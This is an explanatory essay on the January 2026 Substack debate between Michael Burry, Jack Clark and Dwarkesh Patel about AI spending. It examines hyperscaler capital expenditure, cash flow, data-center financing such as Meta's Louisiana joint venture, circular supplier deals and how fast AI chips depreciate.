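# The January 2026 debate between Michael Burry, Jack Clark and Dwarkesh Patel on AI and the economy

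## What was the debate, and who took part?

*The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* is a written debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy, published in January 2026 by Substack, a newsletter platform. The participants were Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 American mortgage crisis; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software, moderated. Technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing equipment for AI and had plans to spend trillions. In their introduction, Substack's editors asked whether this was "a historic misallocation of capital".

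The four wrote the debate in a shared Google document. McKenzie posted eight sets of questions, ranging from the history of AI since 2017 to what they would tell policymakers, and the others typed answers and replied to one another. The format let participants skip questions. When Patel asked how many failed models Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could survive, given how often some of them need to raise money, Clark, who was best placed to know, did not reply. Clark also wrote nothing in the exchanges on returns to capital and on who will keep the profits, so the financial argument is mostly between Burry and Patel.

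The debate was published on January 9, 2026, or very close to it. *Michael Burry Calls For $1 Trillion Nuclear Buildout To Power AI Boom* (Gairola, 2026) reported that Burry posted a passage of it on X that Friday. By Sunday, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn had published a translation, *AI has really arrived, can the economy withstand it?* (2026). The Substack text seems to have been revised soon afterwards. In the translation, Patel would be surprised if the leading AI companies took in more than $100 billion during 2026, but the Substack text now has $200 billion. His range for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can) is 5 to 20 years in the translation and 5 to 15 on Substack. A translator might get a number wrong, but the sentences around the AGI estimate also differ, so a revision is the likelier explanation.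 The revision matters for scoring Patel's revenue forecast because it doubled the ceiling.

### Models, chips and spending

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and writes computer code. Training a model takes a great deal of computing, and so does inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Inference requires this computing every time somebody uses the model. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known as AI labs.

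Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia, which started out making graphics chips, dominates the market. The chips sit in data centers, and the companies that run data centers on the largest scale (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) are called hyperscalers. Their spending on chips and buildings is capital expenditure, money spent on assets meant to last for years. A company spreads the cost of such an asset over the years it expects to use it, rather than subtracting it all from profit at once. Burry thinks the hyperscalers overestimate how long they will use their assets.

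In January 2026 the most discussed models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. (Patel once wrote "Gemini 3.5 Pro" in the debate, apparently by mistake.) Most of the excitement was about coding agents, language models that write code, run it, look at what went wrong and try again with little supervision. Clark wrote that anyone who had last tried the models in November was already "wildly miscalibrated".

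That is a vendor describing its own product, but people outside the company were seeing something similar. In *AI #151*, a weekly survey of AI news from the middle of that month, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that demand for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and a newer related product, Cowork, was overwhelming the company's servers. He also included the mathematician Terence Tao's confirmation that an AI tool had solved one of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. Evans (2026) reported in *4 January 2026* that Nvidia had just paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Groq, a chip start-up that had raised money at a $7 billion valuation in October. Groq's key staff moved to Nvidia as part of the deal.

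### The participants and their interests

Burry trained as a doctor and left medicine to run a hedge fund. In 2005 he began buying contracts that would pay out if mortgage bonds failed. The payout took years, and some of his investors demanded their money back while they waited. He eventually made about $100 million for himself and more than $700 million for the investors who stayed. Michael Lewis told the story in *The Big Short*, which became a film. The trade is some evidence of Burry's judgment, which is why people usually cite it, but it also shows that he can be right about a bubble long before it bursts.

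In November 2025 Burry broke a two-year public silence to warn of an AI bubble (Roytburg, 2025, *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*), and closed his fund to outside money. Within days he had started a newsletter, Cassandra Unchained. It cost $379 a year, and Dubach, in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, notes that he could sell it to his 1.6 million followers on X. One of his early targets was Nvidia, which he compared to Cisco, the maker of networking equipment at the center of the dot-com boom (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). Cisco stayed profitable after the crash, Dubach notes, but people who bought its shares at the peak waited nearly 24 years for the price to recover, so the comparison can hold even if Nvidia is a sound company.

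Burry was also betting on his view. During 2025 he disclosed put options on Nvidia and on Palantir, a software company that had become a favorite of AI investors. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price up to some date, so it gains value when the share falls. Press reports valued the bet at a billion dollars, roughly the value of the shares the options covered, but Burry had paid far less. In *Michael Burry Doesn’t Do Interviews*, an account of a rare interview Burry gave to Lewis, Meier describes the Palantir position as about $10 million of two-year options, a bet that the stock would drop by 75%. In the debate, Burry called the billion-dollar bet "imagined". He did have a financial stake in the answer, though, and he was still trading against AI stocks in September 2026.

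Clark has the most obvious stake of anyone in the document. He is a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, and he writes Import AI, a long-running newsletter on AI research. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and both its sales and its fundraising benefit when people believe that AI is improving fast. Clark also had access to evidence that the others lacked, but he was less free to talk than they were. When the discussion turned to whether AI tools speed up programmers, he answered "without disclosing too much" and said he hoped for published results later in the year.

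Patel started his podcast in 2020 while studying computer science in Texas, and by 2026 he had interviewed many of the AI industry's leaders. He also publishes essays on where AI is heading. He has no model to sell, but his audience comes for AI and he needs his guests' goodwill. Burry, a skeptic, still cited Patel's interview with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, three times, always as evidence against the spending. One of the three citations was Nadella's remark that he had slowed some construction to avoid being stuck with a single generation of chips.

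McKenzie, who used to work at the payments company Stripe, moderated the debate and also gave his own views. He wrote that today's AI is "the floor, not the ceiling", because nobody will ever again have to build on anything worse. Substack hosts both Burry's and Patel's newsletters, so it had a reason to want the piece read. Nobody from a hyperscaler took part, although much of the disputed spending was theirs.

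### What each of them held

Burry argues that companies will not earn back what they are spending on AI. By his figures, Nvidia was selling $400 billion of chips to support less than $100 billion of AI products bought by end users. He also argues that competitors can buy any advantage a company gets from AI. He does not dispute that the technology is useful, and he makes all his charts with Claude.

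Patel thinks nearly everything depends on how fast AI improves. He argues that if a single Nvidia chip could do the work of the most productive human minds, the world is investing far too little, and he considers progress in models' abilities a better guide to this than their revenue so far. But he expects AGI to take 5 to 15 years, because today's models still lack a central part of how people learn, which is picking up a job over months as a new employee does.

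Clark's main point was that AI progress had kept surprising people, including him. He thought it might start to compound if AI systems became able to do the research that produces better AI systems. He put the likelihood that any such system existed in January 2026 at "essentially zero", but he saw very early signs of AI doing parts of that research.

These views conflict less than the word "debate" suggests. Burry is asking about equipment that he expects to be obsolete within a few years, and most of Patel's dates for AGI are further off than that. AI could easily transform the economy in the 2030s while the people who paid for the chips of 2025 lose their money, as many investors in railways and fiber-optic cable did. For Burry to be wrong about the money, AI has to become valuable enough to repay the investment while the current chips are still running, and its suppliers have to be able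 to charge for it.

### What had surprised them since 2017

McKenzie opened by asking what an audience from 2017 would find surprising about 2025. In 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on.

Clark answered by describing how AI research had changed. In 2017 most people in the field expected general intelligence to come from agents that started with no knowledge and learned by practice, so the labs trained programs to play Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. The programs became superhuman at those games but did not gain more general abilities. Training on huge collections of data succeeded instead. The transformer made this efficient, and "scaling laws" let researchers estimate in advance how much a model would improve with more data and computing power. Clark enjoyed the labs' return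 to building agents, which now start with a language model that already contains a great deal of knowledge.

Burry's surprises were commercial:

- Google had the researchers, the chips, a language model of its own and the enormous reach of Search, and it let a start-up get ahead.
- A chatbot set off trillions of dollars of spending, though he saw its early uses as little more than search, coding and cheating at school.
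- Nvidia still dominated. He had expected small language models, and chips designed for a single purpose, to have taken over by now.

Burry's forecast about Nvidia failed, but he renewed it a few answers later, when he wrote that such chips and models "are the future for most use cases in AI". He may have been early again, but the Groq deal suggests another possibility. Former members of Google's AI chip team had founded Groq, and Nvidia could pay for its technology and hire its key people.

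Patel was surprised that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept swapping places every few months, because he had expected one company to pull ahead and stay there. He was also surprised that private markets could fund investment worth several percent of GDP, when a few years earlier people had assumed that AGI would need a government program like the Manhattan Project. If he had seen the models of late 2025 in 2017, he would have guessed that they would put half of all white-collar workers out of work, but any actual effect on jobs was so small that it took "spreadsheet microscopes" to see.

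### Where they agreed, and how the press took it

No participant thought AI was a fad. Burry and Patel saw little effect on employment so far. They also agreed that if no producer can keep the profits, customers benefit, which Patel said "sounds great". Patel and Clark agreed that the evidence on AI's effect on programmers' productivity was contradictory. Burry asked whether Google was winning, and Patel and Clark answered that the race looked more competitive than ever.

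The warmest agreement came at the end, when Burry proposed spending a trillion dollars on small nuclear reactors and a new electricity grid, and Clark strongly agreed about the need for energy. Patel wrote nothing about electricity, so Wallstreetcn went too far when it summarized this as a consensus that energy is the ultimate bottleneck for AI.

Burry's passage on reactors was the first part of the debate to spread. When he posted it on X, he replaced "senior policymakers" with the account names of Donald Trump, JD Vance and other politicians. Gairola reported the post as an appeal to the president and vice president, without mentioning the debate, and IBTimes UK's *The Big Short's Michael Burry Reveals the Only Way* reported it the same way. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology research firm Futurum Group, shared the post and said that Burry was right about regulation and that talk of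 a bubble was nonsense.

Coverage then moved to a story about Warren Buffett, who owned a department store in Baltimore in the late 1960s. He had to install an escalator because the store across the street had one, and neither store gained by it. Burry expects most corporate spending on AI to turn out the same way. Kollmeyer led with this comparison and Burry's attacks on Nvidia and Palantir in *Why Michael Burry's AI skepticism can be explained by an escalator*, published by MarketWatch on January 12, and added that Nvidia's shares had risen 38% over the previous year. Jain (2026) retold the story on January 18 in *Michael Burry Warns Of AI Bubble, Cites Warren Buffett's Past Retail Misstep*.

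The press mostly treated a four-way conversation as a Burry interview. *Buffett's escalator*, Krasnova's article for the investment site Oninvest, printed only his answers. Zvi was an exception and picked out two remarks about work. Patel had found language models better than the human tutors he tried to hire, and Burry had said that, facing an $800 bill for a plumber or an electrician, he might just ask Claude. Zvi commented that a plumber's fee is mostly for knowing which part to turn, so the trade can lose business to an AI that can't do the physical work. Neither the MarketWatch story nor the Oninvest one included Clark's warning about AI that builds AI, which he had called his main worry.

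## How much is being spent on AI infrastructure, and who is financing it?

The debate came out a few weeks before Amazon and Meta announced how much they would spend in 2026. The plans were enormous, and they grew during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital expenditure of the four largest spenders:

| Company | Plan for 2026, start of year | Plan for 2026, October | Spent July–September |
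|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140+ billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $640+ billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

Company statements match these figures, except for Microsoft's number at the start of the year, which is Fitzgerald's estimate. Meta (2026) gave the $115–135 billion range with its January results. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon had spent $128 billion in 2025. Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, which it blamed on other companies delivering capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still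 exceeded supply.

The four companies spent $210 billion in three months, which was 84% more than a year earlier and 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon's $79 billion includes spending on robots and satellites, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for only $51 billion. But the table leaves out everyone else who is building data centers.

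The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.2 trillion for cloud companies worldwide, according to a September headline on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

### What is left after the spending

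Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. The company can return it to shareholders, use it to pay down debt or save it for a bad year. In the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came after June, when the figure was still $151 billion.

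Amazon (2026) reported that its operations generated $168 billion in cash over those twelve months, 29% more than in the previous twelve. But its spending on property and equipment rose by $95 billion, so its free cash flow fell from $15 billion to minus $42 billion.

Alphabet's third quarter looks similar. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $42.3 billion from operations and spent $51.4 billion. It raised more than the difference by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares, whereas a year earlier it had been buying its shares back. Part of the shortfall was temporary, because Alphabet was also paying a European fine and building up a stock of its own AI chips to sell. But even over the first nine months of the year, which are a fairer test, capital expenditure ($132 billion) was larger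 than cash from operations ($127 billion).

Meta also spent $2.1 billion more cash than it generated in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Of the four companies, only Microsoft had cash left over.

Burry wrote that the planned spending "overwhelms the balance sheets and cash flow" of even the hyperscalers. He turned out to be right about cash flow in less than a year. His claim about balance sheets is weaker, because a company that makes $26 billion in a quarter can borrow for a long time. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

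Burry also thought that the stock market had stopped rewarding companies for building more. Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) that after the October results, Alphabet lost almost 13%, or about $500 billion, in a day, and Amazon fell about 7% in late trading, while Microsoft rose about 4%. This mostly fits Burry's view, but Alphabet's investors were also worried about slowing growth in search advertising, and Microsoft's shares rose even though it was also spending heavily.

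### Can markets sustain it?

Patel was surprised that "good ol'-fashioned markets" could pay for AI investment worth several percent of GDP. He has been right about the amount so far. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the four companies' plans for 2026 come to about 2.3% of it, and a trillion dollars in 2027 would be about 3%. The comparison is rough because some of the data centers are abroad.

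It is less clear whether markets were sustaining the boom. Through September 2026 the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive, meaning their operations had brought in more cash than they spent on buildings and equipment. Advertising, online shopping and office software were paying for most of the boom. Only the managers of a few very profitable companies had to be convinced that AI would be profitable, not lenders or new shareholders.

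Raising spending from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times the free cash flow the companies had left. Their operations will bring in more cash in 2027, but probably not $270 billion more, so outside investors will have to supply a good part of the difference.

Those investors are still lending, but at higher interest rates. Li reported in *Meta pays the price for "burning money" on AI* in July 2026 that companies had already issued $270 billion of AI-related bonds that year by Bank of America's count, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. Bonds for a Meta data center in Texas had just sold at a yield of about 7.5%, about half a percentage point above that day's yield on bonds for a very similar Meta project in Louisiana. Weaker borrowers have had a harder time. CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors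 big concessions in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

The companies have also made commitments that make it harder for them to stop spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) put the total at $1.08 trillion, or about two years of Alphabet's revenue, with obligations extending past 2031. Much of this will appear as capital expenditure in later years, so adding the commitments to capital expenditure would count the same equipment twice. If demand for AI disappoints in 2028, Alphabet will still have to honor contracts it signed in 2026.

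Meta's commitments are smaller but large for its size. In its first-quarter filing, Meta (2026) listed $183 billion of leases that had not started, with terms of up to 30 years, and $238 billion of contracts it cannot cancel. The $59 billion of bonds it had issued were a small part of its total obligations.

### Burry's argument about loans and leases

Burry criticized the role of private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets) in the financing. He wrote that "much of this is being securitized as if the assets last two decades", while the hyperscalers can back out every four or five years. Securitizing loans means turning the income from them into bonds that investors can buy. He predicted "stranded assets", meaning buildings and equipment that nobody wants to pay for.

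A fund sets up a company that builds a data center with money borrowed over about 20 years. A hyperscaler rents the finished building, but its first lease lasts only four or five years, and the rent over that time repays only a small part of the debt. On this reasoning, the lenders are counting on the tenant to renew several times, or on another tenant to pay as much. But a hyperscaler is most likely to leave when there is too much computing capacity, which is also when the building is hard to rent out. Burry adds that today's data centers won't be able to handle the chips of a few years from now. If so, the building might be hard to rent out even in a healthy market.

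This would be a serious flaw in a loan if nothing else protected the lender. So it matters what the contracts actually provide.

### A worked example from Louisiana

In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, formed a joint venture to build a data center campus called Hyperion. Meta (2025) put the cost at about $27 billion. The Blue Owl funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%.

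Beignet Investor, a company created to hold the Blue Owl funds' stake, borrows the money instead of Meta. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58% interest, according to *Study: META & Blue Owl JV*, a newsletter analysis of the deal. The bonds run until 2049. PIMCO, a large bond investor, bought some of them, and Fortune (2025) reported that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion.

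Meta's leases start in 2029, last four years and commit it to $12.3 billion of rent in total. Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years. So Burry described the mismatch accurately. If Beignet repaid the bonds in equal yearly installments over the 20 years from 2029, each installment would be roughly $2.5 billion, and most of each early installment would cover interest. Beignet would still owe roughly $24 billion of the original $27.3 billion when the first leases end in 2033.

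What Burry left out is that Meta has promised to cover much of the loss if it goes. For the first 16 years it guarantees the value of the campus, starting at about $28 billion and declining over time. Say that the guaranteed value in 2033 is $25 billion (Meta has not published the schedule, so this is an invented figure) and that Meta decides to leave:

- If the campus is still worth $25 billion, Meta pays nothing. The venture can find another tenant or sell.
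- If the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta owes the venture the missing $10 billion.
- If the campus is worth nothing, Meta owes the full $25 billion.

Meta can leave cheaply only if someone else wants the building. The guarantee has conditions, but it was strong enough for the rating agency S&P to rate the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. Meta also bears much of the construction risk. According to the newsletter, it must pay rent even if the buildings are late, and it covers costs that go more than 5% over budget. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

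The bondholders could still lose money if Meta itself is in trouble or if the guaranteed value falls faster than the debt. The guarantee also ends around 2045, when about $8.5 billion would still be owed, assuming equal installments. The Blue Owl funds are more exposed because they get paid after the bondholders. But if AI disappoints and Meta walks away in 2033, Meta would probably lose the most.

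Another detail counts against Burry here. The $27 billion pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, and it does not pay for chips. Alphabet expects its data centers to last from 7 to 40 years and its servers six, so a loan of two decades against a building is not absurd in the way that a loan of two decades against chips would be. (Even six years may be too long for the chips, as Burry argues elsewhere in the debate.)

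Burry has a better case on how visible the risk is. Meta's balance sheet shows a $2.4 billion investment in the venture, while the notes to the same accounts give its maximum possible loss as $46 billion, mainly from the rent and the guarantee. Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payout unlikely. It keeps the debt off its books because it says it does not control the decisions that matter most to the venture, such as finding new tenants. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but named it a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that were especially hard to audit. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) called this "a bright red flag".

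Meta also pays more under this arrangement than it would by issuing its own bonds. Its bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44%, over a percentage point less than Beignet's. The newsletter estimates the extra cost at $6.5 billion over the life of the deal, which is too high because it assumes that none of the debt is repaid before the deal ends. Still, Meta is paying billions of dollars for the right to leave and for a balance sheet that shows less debt.

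Hyperscalers usually sign leases of at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow, so Burry's "four to five years" is too short as a general description. But Meta has since reused the deal's structure for a data centre in El Paso, Texas. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BlackRock holds the 80% stake in that project and that Meta has given the same kind of guarantee.

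The lenders to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, have less protection. CoreWeave borrows against the chips and specific customer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reviewed the loan terms in *CoreWeave*. Under one loan, lenders advance 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another, and press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI respectively. The customer pays only if CoreWeave delivers the computing, so a construction delay can cut off the income meant to repay the loan. If the contract fails, the lender is left with used chips. Burry's warning that private credit would "get destroyed" if chips last only two or three years applies much better to loans like these than to the Louisiana financing.

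### Is private credit as big as Burry said?

Burry claimed that private credit was financing the boom "as much as or more than public capital markets". He gave no figures, and private loans are hard to count because many are never disclosed. The evidence on the largest spenders is mostly against his claim.

Even Meta, which has used private money more conspicuously than the other three, has raised more in the public bond market. It sold $30 billion of ordinary corporate bonds in October 2025 and another $25 billion in April 2026, while the Louisiana and Texas projects together raised about $40 billion. Alphabet raised $41 billion in a single quarter by selling notes and shares.

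The categories also overlap. A private credit firm's funds own most of the Louisiana venture, and the bonds went to selected investors in a private sale. But the bonds are rated and traded, and some of the world's biggest bond managers hold them. Counting them as private credit gives a much larger total than counting only loans that funds make and keep.

Burry may be closer to the truth about smaller companies, which can't issue bonds as cheaply as Alphabet. But his comparison leaves out the largest source of money for the boom as a whole, which until late 2026 was the hyperscalers' own cash.

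### Money that goes in circles

Some of the money comes from companies that sell to one another. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab uses the money to rent computers from a cloud company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker and the cloud company both report $10 billion of sales, and the lab looks like a fast-growing customer, but nobody outside the three companies has bought anything.

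Real arrangements are more complicated because one company can have several roles. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. In the third quarter of 2025, its investment in Anthropic added $9.5 billion to its pre-tax profit without any equivalent sale to a customer. In one quarter of 2026, AWS signed new agreements with OpenAI, with Nvidia, which supplies Amazon, and with Meta, which is building its own data centers. Meta has also promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of capacity from one cloud company over five years if that company can't sell it to others.

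Like investments, guarantees can help finance projects, but no cash changes hands at first. Li cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion to help finance a data center project in Ohio for OpenAI. With the guarantee, OpenAI could borrow more, and it would presumably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

None of this is improper in itself. Carmakers also lend to their customers, and in both cases the financing buys real products, whether cars or chips. A supplier may also know better than a bank whether a customer's business is sound.

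Supplier financing becomes dangerous when the customer has no other way to pay. The supplier's sales then depend on its willingness to keep funding them, and investors who treat those sales as evidence of demand will invest too much. The supplier's losses also come at the same time. If OpenAI could not pay for the Ohio project, Nvidia would probably have to honor its guarantee just as its chip sales were falling. Traders use the term wrong-way risk for the risk that a guarantee comes due when the guarantor is least able to honor it.

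The financing stops being circular when money comes from customers who have no stake in the suppliers, such as a bank that pays for an AI model because it saves work. Some money is clearly coming from such customers. Amazon reported that the largest American companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as a year before. But it gave no dollar figure, and the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out how much of the $220 billion those customers are paying for.

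## How long do AI chips last, and do the accounts overstate profits?

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, but most of that cost will count against profits in later years. Amazon spreads the cost of its servers over its own estimate of how long they will last. Burry thinks the big buyers of AI chips assume lives about twice as long as they should, which makes their reported profits too high.

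### How depreciation moves profit between years

Suppose a company pays $60 billion for servers. If it assumes they will last six years, it subtracts $10 billion from its profit each year as depreciation. If it assumes three years, it subtracts $20 billion a year. The cash paid and the total depreciation are the same either way, but the six-year assumption makes profit $10 billion higher in each of the first three years and $10 billion lower in each of the next three.

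After a single purchase the difference cancels out within six years. When purchases keep growing, it piles up, because each year's new servers widen the gap before the old ones have begun to close it. In this example purchases double by the third year and then level off (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Year | Servers bought | Depreciation, six-year life | Depreciation, three-year life | Extra profit from the longer life |
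|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| 4 | 120 | 65 | 110 | 45 |
| 5 | 120 | 85 | 120 | 35 |
| 6 | 120 | 105 | 120 | 15 |
| 7 | 120 | 115 | 120 | 5 |
| 8 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The extra profit peaks at $45 billion a year and falls to zero by year 8, by which time it totals $180 billion. The company then values its servers at $300 billion on its books, compared with $120 billion if it assumed a three-year life. The higher value is justified if the servers last six years, but if they last only three, the company will have to write off the $180 billion difference.

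The hyperscalers' spending was still growing fast in 2026, so they are near the top of the table, where the choice of useful life for the chips makes a large difference to profit.

### Burry's case against the accounts

Nvidia used to release a new generation of AI chips about every two years and now releases one every year. Each generation does more work for the same electricity. Burry concludes that a chip's real economic life is two or three years, although its owner depreciates it over as many as six. In the debate, he wrote that one could "almost argue" for treating much of the spending as an immediate expense.

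In November 2025, Roytburg reported, Burry estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He thought this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle, a software company that now rents out AI chips, and by 20.8% at Meta. A similar calculation by The Economist that September found a smaller effect. If the chips lasted three years, the annual pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would fall by $26 billion, or about 8%. Burry's estimate covered later years, when the companies would own many more chips.

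If Burry is right that the servers last three years, the $176 billion estimate now looks too low. The four biggest spenders plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. If half of that goes on servers, and the companies bring them into use evenly through the year, depreciating them over three years instead of six would add about $150 billion in expenses by the end of 2028, before counting anything bought in 2027 or 2028.

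Burry has called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (quoted in Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). "Fraud" is the wrong word, because the companies publish the useful lives they assume, and Meta told investors how many billions its latest change saved. Anyone who disagrees with those assumptions can redo the calculation, as Burry did.

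Burry sees more room for concealment in construction in progress, the accounting category for assets that a company has bought but not yet put into service. A company doesn't depreciate these assets, so chips sitting in a finished building without power don't reduce its reported profit, even though newer chips make them less valuable every month. He wrote that equipment "can be there forever" and that he expects companies to hide stranded assets this way.

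The delays are real. Jim Morrow, an investor who agrees with Burry, told Roytburg that data centers in Santa Clara and Northern Virginia were idle because they could not get grid connections. He estimated that $35 billion of chips loses about $1 billion of value for every month it sits unused, which implies a life of about three years. But "forever" is an exaggeration, because American accounting rules require a company to write an asset down when it no longer expects to recover the cost, whether or not the asset is in service. A construction boom would also produce a large balance of unfinished projects even if the accounting were honest, and Burry did not name a company that was abusing the category.

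His other piece of evidence was Satya Nadella's remark to Patel about slowing construction to avoid getting stuck with one generation of chips. Burry called it "a bit of a smoking-gun statement", because Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years. MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground*, a newsletter article by an investor on the other side of Burry's bet, quotes Nadella more fully and draws a different conclusion. Nadella added that later chips will need very different power and cooling, so he didn't want to build several gigawatts of data centers around a single design. A company might spread its purchases over several generations for that reason even if every chip worked for six years.

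That seems the better reading. Still, Nadella evidently expected to regret owning too many of this year's chips when next year's arrived, which suggests he expected the older chips to lose some value.

### Working, worth running, and on the books

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a chip to last. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, and its economic life ends when its work is worth less than the cost of running it. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner chooses to spread its cost. Burry complains that accounting lives are longer than economic ones, so showing that an old chip still works does not answer him.

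A chip's economic life can be surprisingly long, because the owner has already paid for it and only has to cover the running costs. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 11 cents an hour. H100s were renting for more than $2.50 an hour in the autumn of 2026, so even if the rent fell by four-fifths, the owner would still want to keep the chip running.

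The calculation changes if the data center can't get more electricity, because the old chip then takes up power that a new one could use. If the new chip does three times as much work per watt, keeping the old one means giving up two-thirds of the work that power could do. This is the best version of Burry's point about efficiency, and it explains why a chip could become obsolete while it still earns enough to cover its electricity bill. But it only applies to owners who can get the new chips.

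According to MBI Deep Dives, AI chips train the most advanced models when new, move to demanding inference after a year or two, and later run bulk jobs where speed hardly matters. YouTube, for example, might use old chips overnight to turn each new video into a list of numbers for its search and recommendation systems. No viewer is waiting for the result, and an old AI chip still does this more cheaply than an ordinary processor.

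The same article concedes to Burry that a chip earns most of its money while it is new, which matters more than exactly how many years it lasts. If $60 billion of servers bring in half of their lifetime earnings in the first two years, matching the cost to the benefit would mean charging $30 billion in those years. Equal installments over six years would charge only $20 billion. The accounts can therefore overstate current profits even if every chip runs for the full six years. The article notes that no finance chief is volunteering to switch to a faster depreciation method.

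### What the companies assume

Companies have lengthened the useful lives they use to calculate depreciation. According to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates*, which summarizes a press report, Alphabet and Microsoft raised theirs from three years in 2020 to six by late 2025. Meta raised its own from as little as three years to 5.5. Its last increase, in January 2025, alone reduced its depreciation by $2.3 billion over the next nine months.

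The timing only partly supports Burry, though. Microsoft adopted a six-year life in mid-2022 and Alphabet in January 2023, before the rush to buy AI chips had really begun. Their experience was mostly with ordinary servers, which had often outlasted the old assumptions about their lifespan. The more reasonable criticism is that they then applied the same life to AI servers, which cost far more and improve much faster.

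Amazon has already moved partway toward Burry's view. In 2024 it raised the useful life it assumes for its servers to six years, then cut it back to five for some of them from January 2025. In its annual report for 2024, it attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also retired some servers and networking equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million. Amazon did this months before Burry's public warning, but five years is still longer than the two or three he thinks is right.

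Large write-downs of AI chips would be the clearest sign that Burry was right, but a lack of write-downs would be weaker evidence that he was wrong. Under American rules, a company tests a whole group of assets together and writes them down only if it expects them to bring in less cash over their remaining life than their value on the books. Old chips could therefore lose most of their value without being written down, as long as the cloud business around them was doing well.

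### Nvidia's answer and the price of old chips

Nvidia responded to the criticism with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts that named Burry in its opening. According to Dubach, the company said its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still in heavy use. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, made the same argument to investors. *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* (Jain, 2026) reports that she credited CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Programs written for CUDA run on several generations of chips, so an owner can move work from new chips to old ones without rewriting much.

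Burry replied that a chip can be busy without being profitable. He is right that utilization is weak evidence, since an owner will keep a chip running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. Nvidia also has the awkward task of telling customers that each new generation is far better than the last, while telling those customers' investors that the last one is still valuable. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, joked that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, you couldn't give away chips of the H100's generation.

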